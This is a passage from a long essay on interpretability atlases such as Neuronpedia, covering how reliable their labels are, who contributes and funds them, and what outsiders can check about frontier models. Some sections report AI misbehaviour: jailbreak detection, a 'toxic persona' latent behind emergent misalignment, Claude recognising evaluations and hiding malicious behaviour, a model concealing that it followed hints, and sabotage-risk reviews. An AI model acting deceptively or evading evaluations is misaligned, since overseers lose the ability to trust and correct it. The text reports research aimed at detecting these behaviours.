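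The last two rows are the most useful for judging an atlas. When the team ignored the labels and picked whichever latent best separated the training texts, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That closes about 90% of the gap with difference-in-means, so most of the SAEs' detection problem was finding the right latent. This is a rare measurement of how much worse detection can be when a latent is chosen by its label. It may overstate how good the replacement latents are, because a method that only counted words scored 0.914 on the same texts.

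Steering didn't improve, which fits Arad and colleagues' finding that the latents that best track a concept in the input are often not the ones that produce it in the output.

Every concept came from an SAE's own labels, which favoured SAEs in the comparison, but the rival methods, apart from prompting, had the advantage of learning from examples. Wu and colleagues partly blamed Neuronpedia's labels, which they said tend to describe individual tokens and miss broader ideas.

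AxBench's evidence against SAEs depended on the Neuronpedia atlas, which supplied the concepts and the maximum activations that the team used to set the steering strength for the latents. Neuronpedia later hosted a release from the AxBench team alongside the SAEs that had done badly.

### Google DeepMind changes its priorities

The team that had made Gemma Scope did the March 2025 work on harmful requests. They wanted a task that people cared about for its own sake and on which SAEs should have an advantage, so they chose detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. These included prompts with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training.

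The team trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, including jailbreaks the classifiers hadn't seen. Some of the test prompts looked harmful but weren't, for example because they asked only for synonyms of words in a dangerous request. The team hoped that a classifier based on a few meaningful latents would be less likely to learn accidental patterns, and would therefore work better on unfamiliar prompts.

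A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of all the activations, was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single latent couldn't fit the training data. About 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations also did worse, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some relevant information that better labels can't restore.

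Smith and colleagues wrote that they wouldn't have changed course over this result alone. But other groups, including the AxBench team, had also found that SAEs lost to simple methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs as probes and reported that simple baselines could match even their apparent successes, such as spotting accidental patterns and poor-quality datasets. The DeepMind team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

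It still expected SAEs to help explore mysterious failures, where nobody knows in advance what to look for. This is sensible. Someone who can collect examples of a concept should train a probe, which takes little compute and usually works better, but an atlas is more useful to someone who can't yet say what the concept is.

Browsing had also added to the team's doubts. The team remarked that anyone who types an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia will see latents that don't quite match a crisp explanation. Readers don't see these latents in a paper that shows only its best ones.

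Google DeepMind kept supplying atlases, and its Gemma Scope 2 was among Neuronpedia's featured releases in 2026. But in December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, described the team's pivot from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly relevant to making advanced AI go well.

### The case for choosing latents better

Arad and colleagues had already argued in 2025, in response to AxBench, that SAEs steer well if researchers select latents for their effect on the output. Jørgensen and Hansen went further and replaced the labels too.

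Researchers took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they measured how well the latent's firing predicted the tag, dropped latents with little estimated effect on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs. They then ran the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B. They had developed the method on layer 32, so they also tested it on layer 17, which they had not used for tuning.

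With tags from several of the forums, the latents steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA, though worse than prompting. A random sample of 100 latents with their Neuronpedia labels steered about as badly as AxBench had reported.

This is good evidence that the SAEs contain useful steering directions, but it doesn't overturn AxBench. The new test used selected latents and popular topics, while AxBench sampled labels without choosing the ones that worked. The new topics were probably easier, since prompting also did better on them. But easier topics can't explain the whole improvement, because the latents almost caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept.

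In one comparison, the selected latents steered better than random ones even with their original Neuronpedia labels. Some pages therefore already had labels good enough for steering, but visitors had no easy way to tell which.

Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model and don't recommend it for products, but they value it as a test. If steering with a latent makes the model write about baseball, that is evidence for the label "baseball" independent of any particular collection of text.

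### Other parts to browse

Even with better labels, latents may not be the right things to catalogue. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the directions found by the first. It split a latent for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They suggest either looking for other units or choosing an SAE size that suits the task.

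Neuronpedia added several alternatives during 2026. In June it added HeadVis, with pages for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models, according to its publication *The Residual Stream*. In July it added Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented in *Circuits Updates* a version of the lens that discards noisy measurements, with a demonstration on Neuronpedia. In November the site added ICA Lens and new neuron pages.

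*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applies independent component analysis, a statistical method for separating mixed signals, to a model's activations. The method searches for directions whose values are as far from a bell curve as possible. A random direction mixes many influences, so its values roughly follow a bell curve, whereas the values of a direction that responds to something specific are close to zero most of the time and occasionally very large.

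One measure of that distance is excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve. A direction that is on for 1% of tokens and off for the rest would score about 95. The method finds at most as many directions as the activation vector has numbers, which is 768 for GPT-2 Small, compared with 24,576 latents in each of Bloom's SAEs. This leaves far fewer directions to label, but the method can't give every feature its own direction if the model has more than 768 features.

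In a sentence about a bank, the SAE latents mostly peak on one word or a short phrase, while the independent components vary smoothly across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". Some components are close to an SAE latent, such as a GPT-2 component for conditional repetition that has a cosine similarity of 0.75 with its nearest latent. Because the two methods optimise for different things, this agreement makes it less likely that the direction is an artefact of one method. But many components have no close SAE neighbour, so the features a visitor finds depend on which collection they open.

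The strongest challenge to SAE atlases came from people who thought the field had given up on neurons too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, who had worked on OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 neurons, argued that he and others had misread the early evidence for superposition. He attributed the muddled neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 largely to flaws in the network's design, and said weak tools had made the problem look worse. With later improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

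Cammarata then co-wrote *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the Goodfire study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The team switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also traced what drives each neuron and what later parts of the model do with its output. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others.

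AI agents wrote the neurons' descriptions after running experiments on them. Using a description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which makes the test easier. Two other results are harder to get with a vague description. Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron, at least where it fired strongly. Text written from the descriptions also made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

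In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) suggest that earlier atlases made neurons look less interpretable than they are by describing when they fire rather than what they output. One neuron in the chatbot version of Llama-3.1-8B fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron's output adds "John" in both cases. Transluce's label for the neuron, which describes when it fires, doesn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

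Neurons aren't the best tool for every task. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, by the same authors, reports that selected neurons steered about as well as trained methods and detected harmful text better than a keyword search. Classifiers trained on labelled examples usually detected it better than the neurons did, as they had in the comparisons with SAEs. The authors chose the neurons using top activating passages, automatic labels and the Jacobian lens, so an atlas was still a helpful place to start.

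Shone and Dunlap note that most research tools of the period used learned directions and few used neurons. The atlases alone don't explain this, since researchers had published reasons for moving away from neurons, and Transluce had put a full set of neuron labels online in 2024. But searchable atlases of SAE latents gave researchers no reason to reconsider neurons.

### Anthropic turns to nearer problems

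Anthropic had done as much as any organisation to make learned features the usual object of study. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described how far the company's interpretability team had moved from its original programme of understanding models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and working out how they interact. That had proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work it expects to help with AI safety immediately or within about 18 months.

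One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become a less dependable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Another reason is that AI systems have already misbehaved seriously, including cyberattacks on real people and attempts to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what in the situation influenced it.

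Such an investigation starts from an incident, and its aim is to explain what one model did on one occasion. A catalogue of what the model might represent can help, but it doesn't need to be complete. Lindsey reports more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases some production monitors on these tools, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

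## Who contributes to the atlases in 2026

In Neuronpedia's 2023 game, each contribution was a short label for one neuron. By 2026, the typical contributor was a researcher who supplied a whole collection of latents, which language models then labelled.

The game's players wrote a little over 10,000 labels. The database Lin released in March 2025 held more than 50 million, so the players' share was about 1 in 5,000. A single upload can now add more pages than the players labelled. For example, the transcoder on Neuronpedia for one layer of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B has 163,840 latents, about 16 times the number of labels from the game.

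In November 2026 Neuronpedia's home page listed 37 releases, most of them under the names of researchers, universities or companies. David Chanin, who helps write the site's newsletter, had supplied five. Of the nine featured releases, three came from Anthropic, two from members of its fellows programme and two from Google DeepMind. Two older entries still show "Under Peer Review" instead of their authors' names.

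Smaller contributors still matter because they cover models that the large releases miss. In May 2026, Lin and Chanin announced SAEs from Adam Karvonen for four sizes of Qwen 3, and one from Bartosz Cywiński for Olmo 3 32B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each SAE covers only one layer, near the middle of the model. The submission form takes less than five minutes to complete, according to Neuronpedia's *Upload Your SAEs*. Neuronpedia's staff promise a reply within 72 hours and do part of the upload by hand.

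Researchers also contribute code. Before the site became open source, Lin's team had to build whatever each collaboration needed and check it with the researchers, which limited how many collaborations it could take on. Lin wanted researchers to write the technical parts while his team handled the interface and hosting, though he expected his team to keep doing most of the work at first. Others build separate tools around the site. Lin and colleagues describe one by Melissa Wessel that displays two latents side by side, such as one from a Gemma base model and one from its chatbot version.

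### Who wrote the 1.3 million "community explanations"?

In November 2026 Neuronpedia announced pages for 8.6 million neurons and 1.3 million "community explanations". Language models almost certainly wrote most of these explanations, though the phrase recalls the volunteers of 2023. Writing 1.3 million by hand would take about 10,800 hours at 30 seconds each, the pace of the paid workers who described vision neurons. At the 3.6 minutes each that Transluce's expert needed, it would take 78,000 hours, or 39 years of full-time work.

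A few sets of machine-written labels would reach that total. Transluce's set for the chatbot version of Llama-3.1-8B has about 918,000 labels, two for each of 458,752 neurons. This doesn't show that Neuronpedia used them, and neither the announcement's headline nor the documentation names the sets or the models behind the labels.

In its documentation, Neuronpedia describes the labels as "explanations from community researchers", so "community" refers to researchers. The home page gives three releases a "Community" tag: the neurons, *ICA Lens* and a tool from the MIT Media Lab. The tag therefore covers academic researchers and doesn't show that the public took part. The home page credits the neuron release to Neuronpedia itself, so anyone who wants to cite the people behind a label has to find their names elsewhere.

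The labels also leave most of the neurons uncovered, since 1.3 million labels can cover at most about 15% of 8.6 million neurons. The number of models is nine in the announcement and ten in the documentation, but both give the total as 8.6 million neurons. A tenth model may have been added later, in which case it must have fewer than about 100,000 neurons, as GPT-2 Small does with 36,864. One of the two counts could also be wrong.

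Pages for individual latents show more about where a label came from, and the account that requested it isn't always a bot. On the Qwen3-4B page, gemini-2.0-flash had labelled a latent "noticing or placement". A registered user, perhaps seeing that the page needed another label, then requested one from GPT-5, which described the latent as responding to the root "spot", including in names. Testing the latent on a sentence that uses "noticed" instead of "spotted" would help show which label is right.

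Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) allows the site to publicly credit votes and labels to a contributor's username. Contributors can change their usernames at any time, so usernames are a poor permanent record of who contributed what.

A separate atlas, *Neuron Persona Library*, gives a much fuller account of its machine-written labels. Its makers took the 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B one at a time, pushed each one up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" Each push changes the residual stream *h* by adding or subtracting the neuron's output direction *w*, scaled to a chosen length:

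*h* ← *h* ± *α* *r* *w* / ‖*w*‖

Here *r* is the median length of the residual stream after that layer on the same prompt, so at *α* = 1 the push is as long as a typical activation vector. The makers started at *α* = 1.25 and tried weaker pushes if the answer was incoherent. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, it answered "I am a smallpox virus" when they pushed up neuron 271 of layer 7.

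Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, sorted and described the replies. The site's listed limitations include "No human has checked them" and a warning that about a third of replies to strong pushes change when the computer processes the prompts in different batches. The makers reran 580 clear personas in three batch arrangements, and 536 (92%) reproduced. These labels describe what an extreme push does on one prompt, so they are weak evidence about a neuron's normal role. Readers can tell this from the site, but they can't judge how strong the evidence is from the phrase "community explanations" alone.

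### What volunteers can do now

Lin and Chanin asked for help with natural language autoencoders in their May 2026 newsletter. These are pairs of models in which one, the verbalizer, turns activations into English and the other turns the English back into activations. They invited researchers to train new pairs, improve the training method and explain why the verbalizer can sometimes label an SAE latent. Francesco Zaffino had already begun comparing the verbalizer's labels with Neuronpedia's.

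They also asked for reliable evaluations that aren't easy to game, which may be the hardest of these jobs. The obvious score, how well the reconstructor recovers the original activations, can be high even when the description contains a false claim. A better evaluation would check descriptions against something the experimenter already knows. For example, a Neuronpedia user can change "cat" to "dog" in the assistant's reply and see whether the description changes too. But a verbalizer could pass that test by repeating the visible word, so a serious evaluation would need facts that can't be inferred from the visible text.

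Outsiders can run such tests without their own hardware. Neuronpedia lets each user make up to 120 requests an hour, of up to 16 tokens each, to two models with 27 billion and 70 billion parameters. The hourly maximum of 1,920 tokens equals the length of 15 of the 128-token prompts used for a typical feature page. Researchers can ask for a higher limit.

People with less experience can add to Neuronpedia's *Interpretability Explorer*, a map of tools, papers and replications grouped by topic. Lin and colleagues launched it in April 2026. They reasoned that AI had made research tools cheap to build, often for a few dollars, but that other people had trouble finding the results. In the Explorer, which is still in beta, a visitor hovers over a topic and clicks "+ Sub-Item" to add a link to a paper, video or notebook. An entry can help people find a replication, but it isn't evidence of the replication's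 quality.

In their requests, Lin and Chanin asked people not to paste the task into an AI model and paste the answer back: "Please use the AI as a copilot, not the director." They use AI for coding themselves, and now mark their newsletter posts as written by people.

The condition is reasonable, because reviewing a plausible but wrong submission can take longer than generating it. It is stricter than Neuronpedia's practice with labels, since language models wrote millions of them that no person has read. It is also somewhat at odds with MechInterp-Replication, a project that relies on coding agents and that the newsletter had promoted a month earlier, though the project aims to vet what the agents produce.

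### Testing a single weight with a short program

Weightpedia, a project by Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim, catalogues individual weights, which are smaller units than neurons. Each weight is a number that helps determine how strongly one part of a network affects another. They study the OpenAI model trained only on Python code, in which most weights are zero. They pick a nonzero weight at random and try to work out what it does.

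To find out when the weight matters, they set it to zero and measure how much the model's predictions change on many samples of code. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*)

where *pᵢ* is the original probability of token *i* and *qᵢ* is its probability without the weight. Suppose the model gives "range" a probability of 0.8 as the next token, and removing the weight lowers this to 0.5. If all other tokens count as a single alternative, the divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If the probabilities don't change, it is zero.

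The researchers then look at samples with large, medium and small effects, and at what activates the two parts that the weight connects. This avoids the main weakness of pages that show only top examples. They aim to write "a regex or Python function that correctly predicts when this weight matters", as quoted by Lin and colleagues. A regex is a pattern used to search text.

For example, a researcher might guess that a weight matters only immediately after "in" at the start of a for loop. A short program could mark every such position in new code. If it marks 50 positions and the weight matters at 45 of them, 90% of its predictions are right. If the weight also matters at 15 positions the program missed, the program has found 45 of 60 cases, or 75%.

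No scorer model has to interpret a sentence here, so rephrasing a label can't change the result. The researchers still have to decide how large an effect must be to matter, and few short programs could recognise a subject like trade wars. Python is a favourable case because so much of it follows strict rules. When the newsletter appeared, Weightpedia had initial visualizations and some case studies. Marin-Llobet described it as his and Heimersheim's own research, so despite its name it was not yet a crowd-written encyclopedia.

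### How Galaxy Zoo and FlyWire checked their contributors

In other fields, volunteers have produced data that scientists trust. Galaxy Zoo, which began in 2007, asked the public to sort telescope images of galaxies into a few types, such as ellipticals and spirals. Dozens of people classified each galaxy. The astronomers gave more weight to volunteers who usually agreed with the others, and could restrict a study to galaxies on which a large majority agreed. The results mostly matched professional astronomers' classifications of some of the same galaxies.

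Voting works well when people make independent mistakes. If each volunteer is right 80% of the time, a majority of five will be right about 94% of the time. But voting can't remove a bias that the volunteers share. Galaxy Zoo's volunteers reported too many spirals turning anticlockwise, so the astronomers showed them mirror images, in which a real excess would have switched to clockwise. The volunteers still favoured anticlockwise, so the excess came from their own bias.

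FlyWire relied on proofreading instead of votes. It produced the first wiring diagram of an entire adult fruit fly brain. Rivera (2024) reports in *Researchers Create First Adult Fruit Fly Brain Connectome* that anyone can access it. Software traced about 140,000 neurons through electron microscope images, but it sometimes merged two cells or split one. Scientists, paid proofreaders and trained volunteers corrected these mistakes using the images. To check the finished map, experts proofread a sample of neurons again, and the team compared the map with an earlier reconstruction of part of another fly's brain.

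Feature labels have one advantage over both projects, in that anyone who doubts what activates a latent in an open-weight model can run new text through the model and measure the exact activation. That measurement is a firmer reference than an astronomer's opinion. Deciding which text to run is difficult, though, because a label covers far more sentences than anyone can test, whereas a FlyWire proofreader has a definite set of images to consult.

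Independent judgements are scarcer. Many pages have only one or two labels, often from explainers that saw the same top examples. Free-text labels are also hard to count as votes, as Lin found with "banana" and "bananas". Yes-or-no answers about whether a passage fits a label would be easier to pool, but raters who answered such questions about images for Oikarinen and colleagues often disagreed.

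The mirror test would also work well for atlases. Maintainers could show raters or scorer models the same passages with a deliberately wrong label and see how often they accept it. If they accept it nearly as often as the real one, their approval is weak evidence that a label is correct.

Neither project shows how to check whether a label names a concept that the network uses, because no expert already knows the answer. Artificial data partly substitute for that knowledge. In 2026 Chanin released SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with about 16,000 artificial features that are known in advance, so researchers can see which ones an SAE recovers. Lin and colleagues report results for five types of SAE. The benchmark tests SAEs, not labels, and an SAE that does well on artificial features could still do badly on a real model.

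### Who pays for Neuronpedia and who maintains it

Decode Research built and runs Neuronpedia, and Lin is its primary contributor. Ashgro hosts the project as a fiscal sponsor, which lets a small group receive donations through an established organisation. In January 2025 Neuronpedia had no advertising and no plans to make money.

Neuronpedia depends on grants and gifts. It names Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, AISTOF (the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund), Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters, but its home page gives no amounts, so an outsider can't tell whether the site could survive the loss of any one funder. Decode's donation page on Every.org shows one named donor, David Chanin, who also contributes his SAEs and time to the project.

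Anthropic supports the site and also supplies some of its most prominent tools. This creates a possible conflict of interest, because the site's team might be slow to publicise those tools' faults. There is little sign of this so far. When Lin and Chanin introduced Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, they made "confabulation" their word of the day and asked outsiders for better tests. Anthropic's interests could also influence what the small team builds next, even if nobody at the company asks for anything, and that would be harder to notice.

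The Neuronpedia team's limited time already affects what it can offer. In November 2025 it switched its newsletter to bullet points so that it could publish updates more often. In May 2026 it dropped an AI-generated podcast about its posts because the podcast wasn't worth the time. These changes are sensible, but the same few people also review uploads, keep the servers running and choose the default explainers. One mistake in a default prompt could affect millions of labels before anyone outside the team noticed.

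Copies of the code and data protect the existing pages better than they protect this continuing work. New atlases on other sites reduce the dependence a little. Tigges and colleagues published their neuron atlas on Goodfire's site, and *Neuron Persona Library* has its own. But a researcher comparing labels across all three atlases has to search each one separately, and the method for deciding what a neuron's label should describe differs from one atlas to the next.

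## What outsiders can check about frontier models

None of the 40 models Neuronpedia listed in October 2026 is a Claude or Gemini model. The three from OpenAI are GPT-2 Small, the open-weight chatbot gpt-oss-20b, and a model trained only on Python code. Anthropic supplied several of the site's main tools but none of its models. The newer entries include Google's Gemma 4 31B, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and one of the largest older ones is Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. All are open-weight models, which Neuronpedia can run and record itself.

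A listed model may not have a full atlas. For example, no release on the same page mentions DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so a visitor may find general tools for it but no labelled latents.

The best coverage comes from developers who published SAEs for their own open models. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 provides SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3, so users can look up latents and trace how they influence one another. Neuronpedia lists Gemma 3 in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each as a base model and as a chatbot. The chatbot versions help with a weakness of the first Gemma Scope, which had few latents from chatbots. Alibaba's Qwen Scope offers SAEs for Qwen models. Google has published nothing comparable for its closed Gemini models.

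### What Anthropic has shown of Claude

In May 2024 Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues) described latents from a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. The largest SAE had about 34 million latents. The best-known latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and others responded to code errors, flattery or deception.

Anthropic chose the layer, the training text and the latents to discuss, and it released neither Claude's weights nor the SAEs. Readers could judge whether a label fitted the examples shown, but they couldn't enter a sentence about the Brooklyn Bridge to see whether the Golden Gate latent fired on that too. For about a day, Anthropic let the public chat with a version of Claude with that latent turned up, and the model kept bringing conversations back to the bridge. Users saw only the resulting text and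 couldn't change the latent or its strength.

In March 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues) presented attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, including one for the Dallas prompt. The team tested the graphs by altering activations inside the model, a test no reader could repeat. It reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The published cases came from that quarter, so readers can't check whether the method fails most often on the prompts that matter for safety.

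Outsiders could, though, try the method on open models with Neuronpedia's tracing tool. The main argument that open atlases widen scrutiny of closed models is that outsiders can test a laboratory's method even though they can't check its results. Two cases from 2025 and 2026 show how far this argument holds.

### A misaligned persona in GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen

Researchers had found that training a chatbot further on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it malicious on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) looked for the cause. The team trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in one field, ran the original and retrained models on the same questions, and used an SAE to measure the activation of every latent in both. They ranked the latents by how much their activation had risen,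 then steered with the top-ranked ones to see which changed the model's behaviour.

The top examples for one latent included quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team called it a "toxic persona" latent. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down made the retrained model behave better. Outsiders could not check these results because they had neither GPT-4o's weights nor the SAE.

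Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen reproduced the work on the chatbot versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In November 2025, Neuronpedia published their labeled latents online for seven layers of each model. Visitors could enter new text and steer the Llama model, so they could adjust a supposed persona latent themselves and read the output.

The reproduction supports the claims that OpenAI's procedure works for people outside OpenAI and that the pattern it found isn't peculiar to GPT-4o. It doesn't show that OpenAI's latent has the right label, because the Llama latent is a different direction in a different model, and Arditi and Chen had to search for it. A search through thousands of latents for one that makes a model malicious may also succeed for uninteresting reasons. A visitor could test for that by steering with random latents and counting how many have the same effect.

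### How the Jacobian lens works

On 6 July 2026 Anthropic announced the Jacobian lens, a new way to read a model's activations, in *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The full paper is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026). The Jacobian lens improves on an older tool, the logit lens, which treats a middle layer's activations as if they were the last layer's and ranks the tokens the model would produce if it stopped there. The ranking is often unreadable in earlier layers, which represent things differently from the last layer.

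The Jacobian lens adds a translation step. Let *h*_ℓ,*t* be the residual stream at layer ℓ on token *t*. A tiny change to it will alter the final layer's activations on that token and on later ones, and a matrix of rates of change, the Jacobian, describes how. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over many positions in 1,000 prompts that resembled training text:

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t′* / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*, for all *t′* ≥ *t*

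To read an activation, a user multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's usual last steps:

lens(*h*_ℓ) = softmax(*W* norm(*J*_ℓ *h*_ℓ))

Here norm is the model's rescaling, *W* is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest probabilities are the readout.

Averaging over prompts separates what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say from its effect in one prompt. Neuronpedia's example is the question of how many legs a web-spinning animal has. Suppose that strengthening one direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 in three prompts. It raises the score of "eight" by 1.2 in the first prompt, which is about legs, and by nothing in the other two. A lens fitted to the first prompt alone would rank "eight" higher. The averages are 0.5 for "spider" and 0.4 for "eight", so a lens fitted to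 all three ranks "spider" higher. With more prompts unrelated to legs, the average for "eight" would fall close to zero.

Each direction in the lens is already paired with a token, so labeling it doesn't require an explainer model. But the lens covers only concepts that fit in one token, and Gurnee and colleagues found the readouts noisy in roughly the first third of the model. The tokens also still need interpreting. For example, "fake" might refer to a forged document or to the possibility that the whole situation is a test.

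In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "injection" while the model read fabricated search results, though its reply didn't necessarily mention them. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed that Claude had recognised an evaluation, and removing the representations of that recognition could bring out hidden malicious behaviour. The team also swapped the representation of "Spanish" for that of "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage. Claude then answered "French" when asked which language it was reading, but it could still continue the passage in Spanish.

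### Testing the lens without Claude

Anthropic published interactive readouts for selected Sonnet 4.5 prompts, while Neuronpedia hosted the working tool on open models. Within days, the site had added ten more models. It offered ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest of which was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* walks readers through a small reproduction on an open model.

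Anthropic also invited commentaries and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the original paper, pointed out that it hadn't shown "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into awareness that they see in human brains. They proposed experiments to look for it. New analyses in later versions of the paper showed that, given ambiguous evidence, Claude's early layers represented the ambiguity, but the readout in later layers soon settled on one interpretation. Many of the estimated 25 or so active concepts also turned out to be near-duplicates, and together they amounted to around six coherent ideas.

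This was real influence on research into a closed model. But Anthropic picked the commentators and ran the analyses, and the two neuroscientists contributed through exchanges with one of its researchers, Jack Lindsey. Four other commentators specialise in AI consciousness and moral status.

The remaining commentator was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Working from an advance draft, he and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, reproduced several of the findings on Qwen3.6-27B. They fitted their lens on 25 passages of 128 tokens, and a coding agent did much of the work. They also made a new finding on ambiguous sentences, where the lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean". Suppressing those tokens' directions made the model worse at working out the context. Nanda calls these results preliminary.

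His reproduction also shows why a second model can't stand in for the first. Given the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model may first identify France and then work out Paris, or it may combine a general sense of Frenchness with the need for a capital, without any intermediate step. In Claude's middle layers, swapping out "France" changed the answer more than swapping out "Paris" did, which favours the two-step account. On some of the Qwen prompts Nanda examined, the two swaps worked about equally well. Someone who had only Qwen couldn't have ruled out the simpler account on those prompts, and nobody outside Anthropic could rerun the experiment on Claude to see how often each account holds there.

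Another outsider, a self-described beginner who had AI write the code, reported that the Jacobian lens failed on GPT-2. The tester compared it with the logit lens on 60 prompts. The logit lens was better at recovering the model's next token at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. The Jacobian lens also did worse when the target was any of the next five tokens. The next-token comparison is partly unfair, since the Jacobian lens is meant to capture everything the model might say later, but the five-token result is harder to dismiss. The tester used 30 passages, then 150. Having too few passages is unlikely to explain the result, because Anthropic's own tests found that ten prompts work almost as well as 1,000.

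GPT-2 may be a poor test of the Jacobian lens, because the logit lens works unusually well on it and its two smallest versions may do little of the hidden reasoning that the Jacobian lens is meant to reveal. The failure on GPT-2 is a reason to doubt that the Jacobian lens is better on every model, but it is very weak evidence about Sonnet 4.5.

In the most practical test, another outsider used Neuronpedia's lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect when the model followed hints without admitting it. The lens scored 0.746 and a simple method based on word frequencies scored 0.690, a gap smaller than the margin the tester had set in advance. The controls scored 0.591, which the tester counted as chance, though the reported range of 0.532 to 0.659 would exclude chance if guessing scores 0.5. Nanda seems about right that the lens is more useful for suggesting what a model might be thinking than for confirming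 it.

### Why open models may not be enough

Reproducing a result on an open model gives stronger evidence about a closed model when the two models are more alike. Suppose a reader thinks a claim about Claude is 50% likely to be true. If the same experiment would succeed on Qwen 80% of the time when the claim is true and 30% when it is false, a success raises the reader's confidence to 73%. If the models differ so much that those figures are 55% and 45%, a success raises it only to 55%. Nobody knows which figures are closer to the truth. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they do, small models could be poor guides to the largest ones on the questions that matter most.

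Developers also choose what outsiders get to test. Outsiders could reproduce the misaligned-persona work because OpenAI described its method, and the Jacobian lens spread quickly because Anthropic released code and shared a draft. A company could just as easily withhold an embarrassing finding, and no open atlas would reveal the omission. Nanda thought the lens was worth trying on Gemini, which his own team can do but his readers can't.

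An atlas doesn't give access to a deployed system either. A commercial chatbot usually comes with hidden instructions, filters and monitors that aren't part of the model's weights. Outsiders can test the whole product by sending it prompts, but Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Such tests can easily miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 100,000, an auditor who sends 10,000 random prompts has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. An auditor with the weights can calculate which inputs are likely to cause failures, examine activations, or retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. The paper adds that auditors need information about how the company trained, tested and deployed the model.

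Members of the public therefore have only shallow access to frontier models, and most of the models they can study in depth aren't at the frontier. The exception is an open-weight model that people use directly. Someone running Gemma 3 27B, for example, can use Gemma Scope 2 to check that same model.

### METR reads the private evidence

The closest outside scrutiny of Claude has come from negotiated access. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft and other internal materials, answered questions in writing and let METR interview staff. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal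 models, including the models' raw written reasoning.

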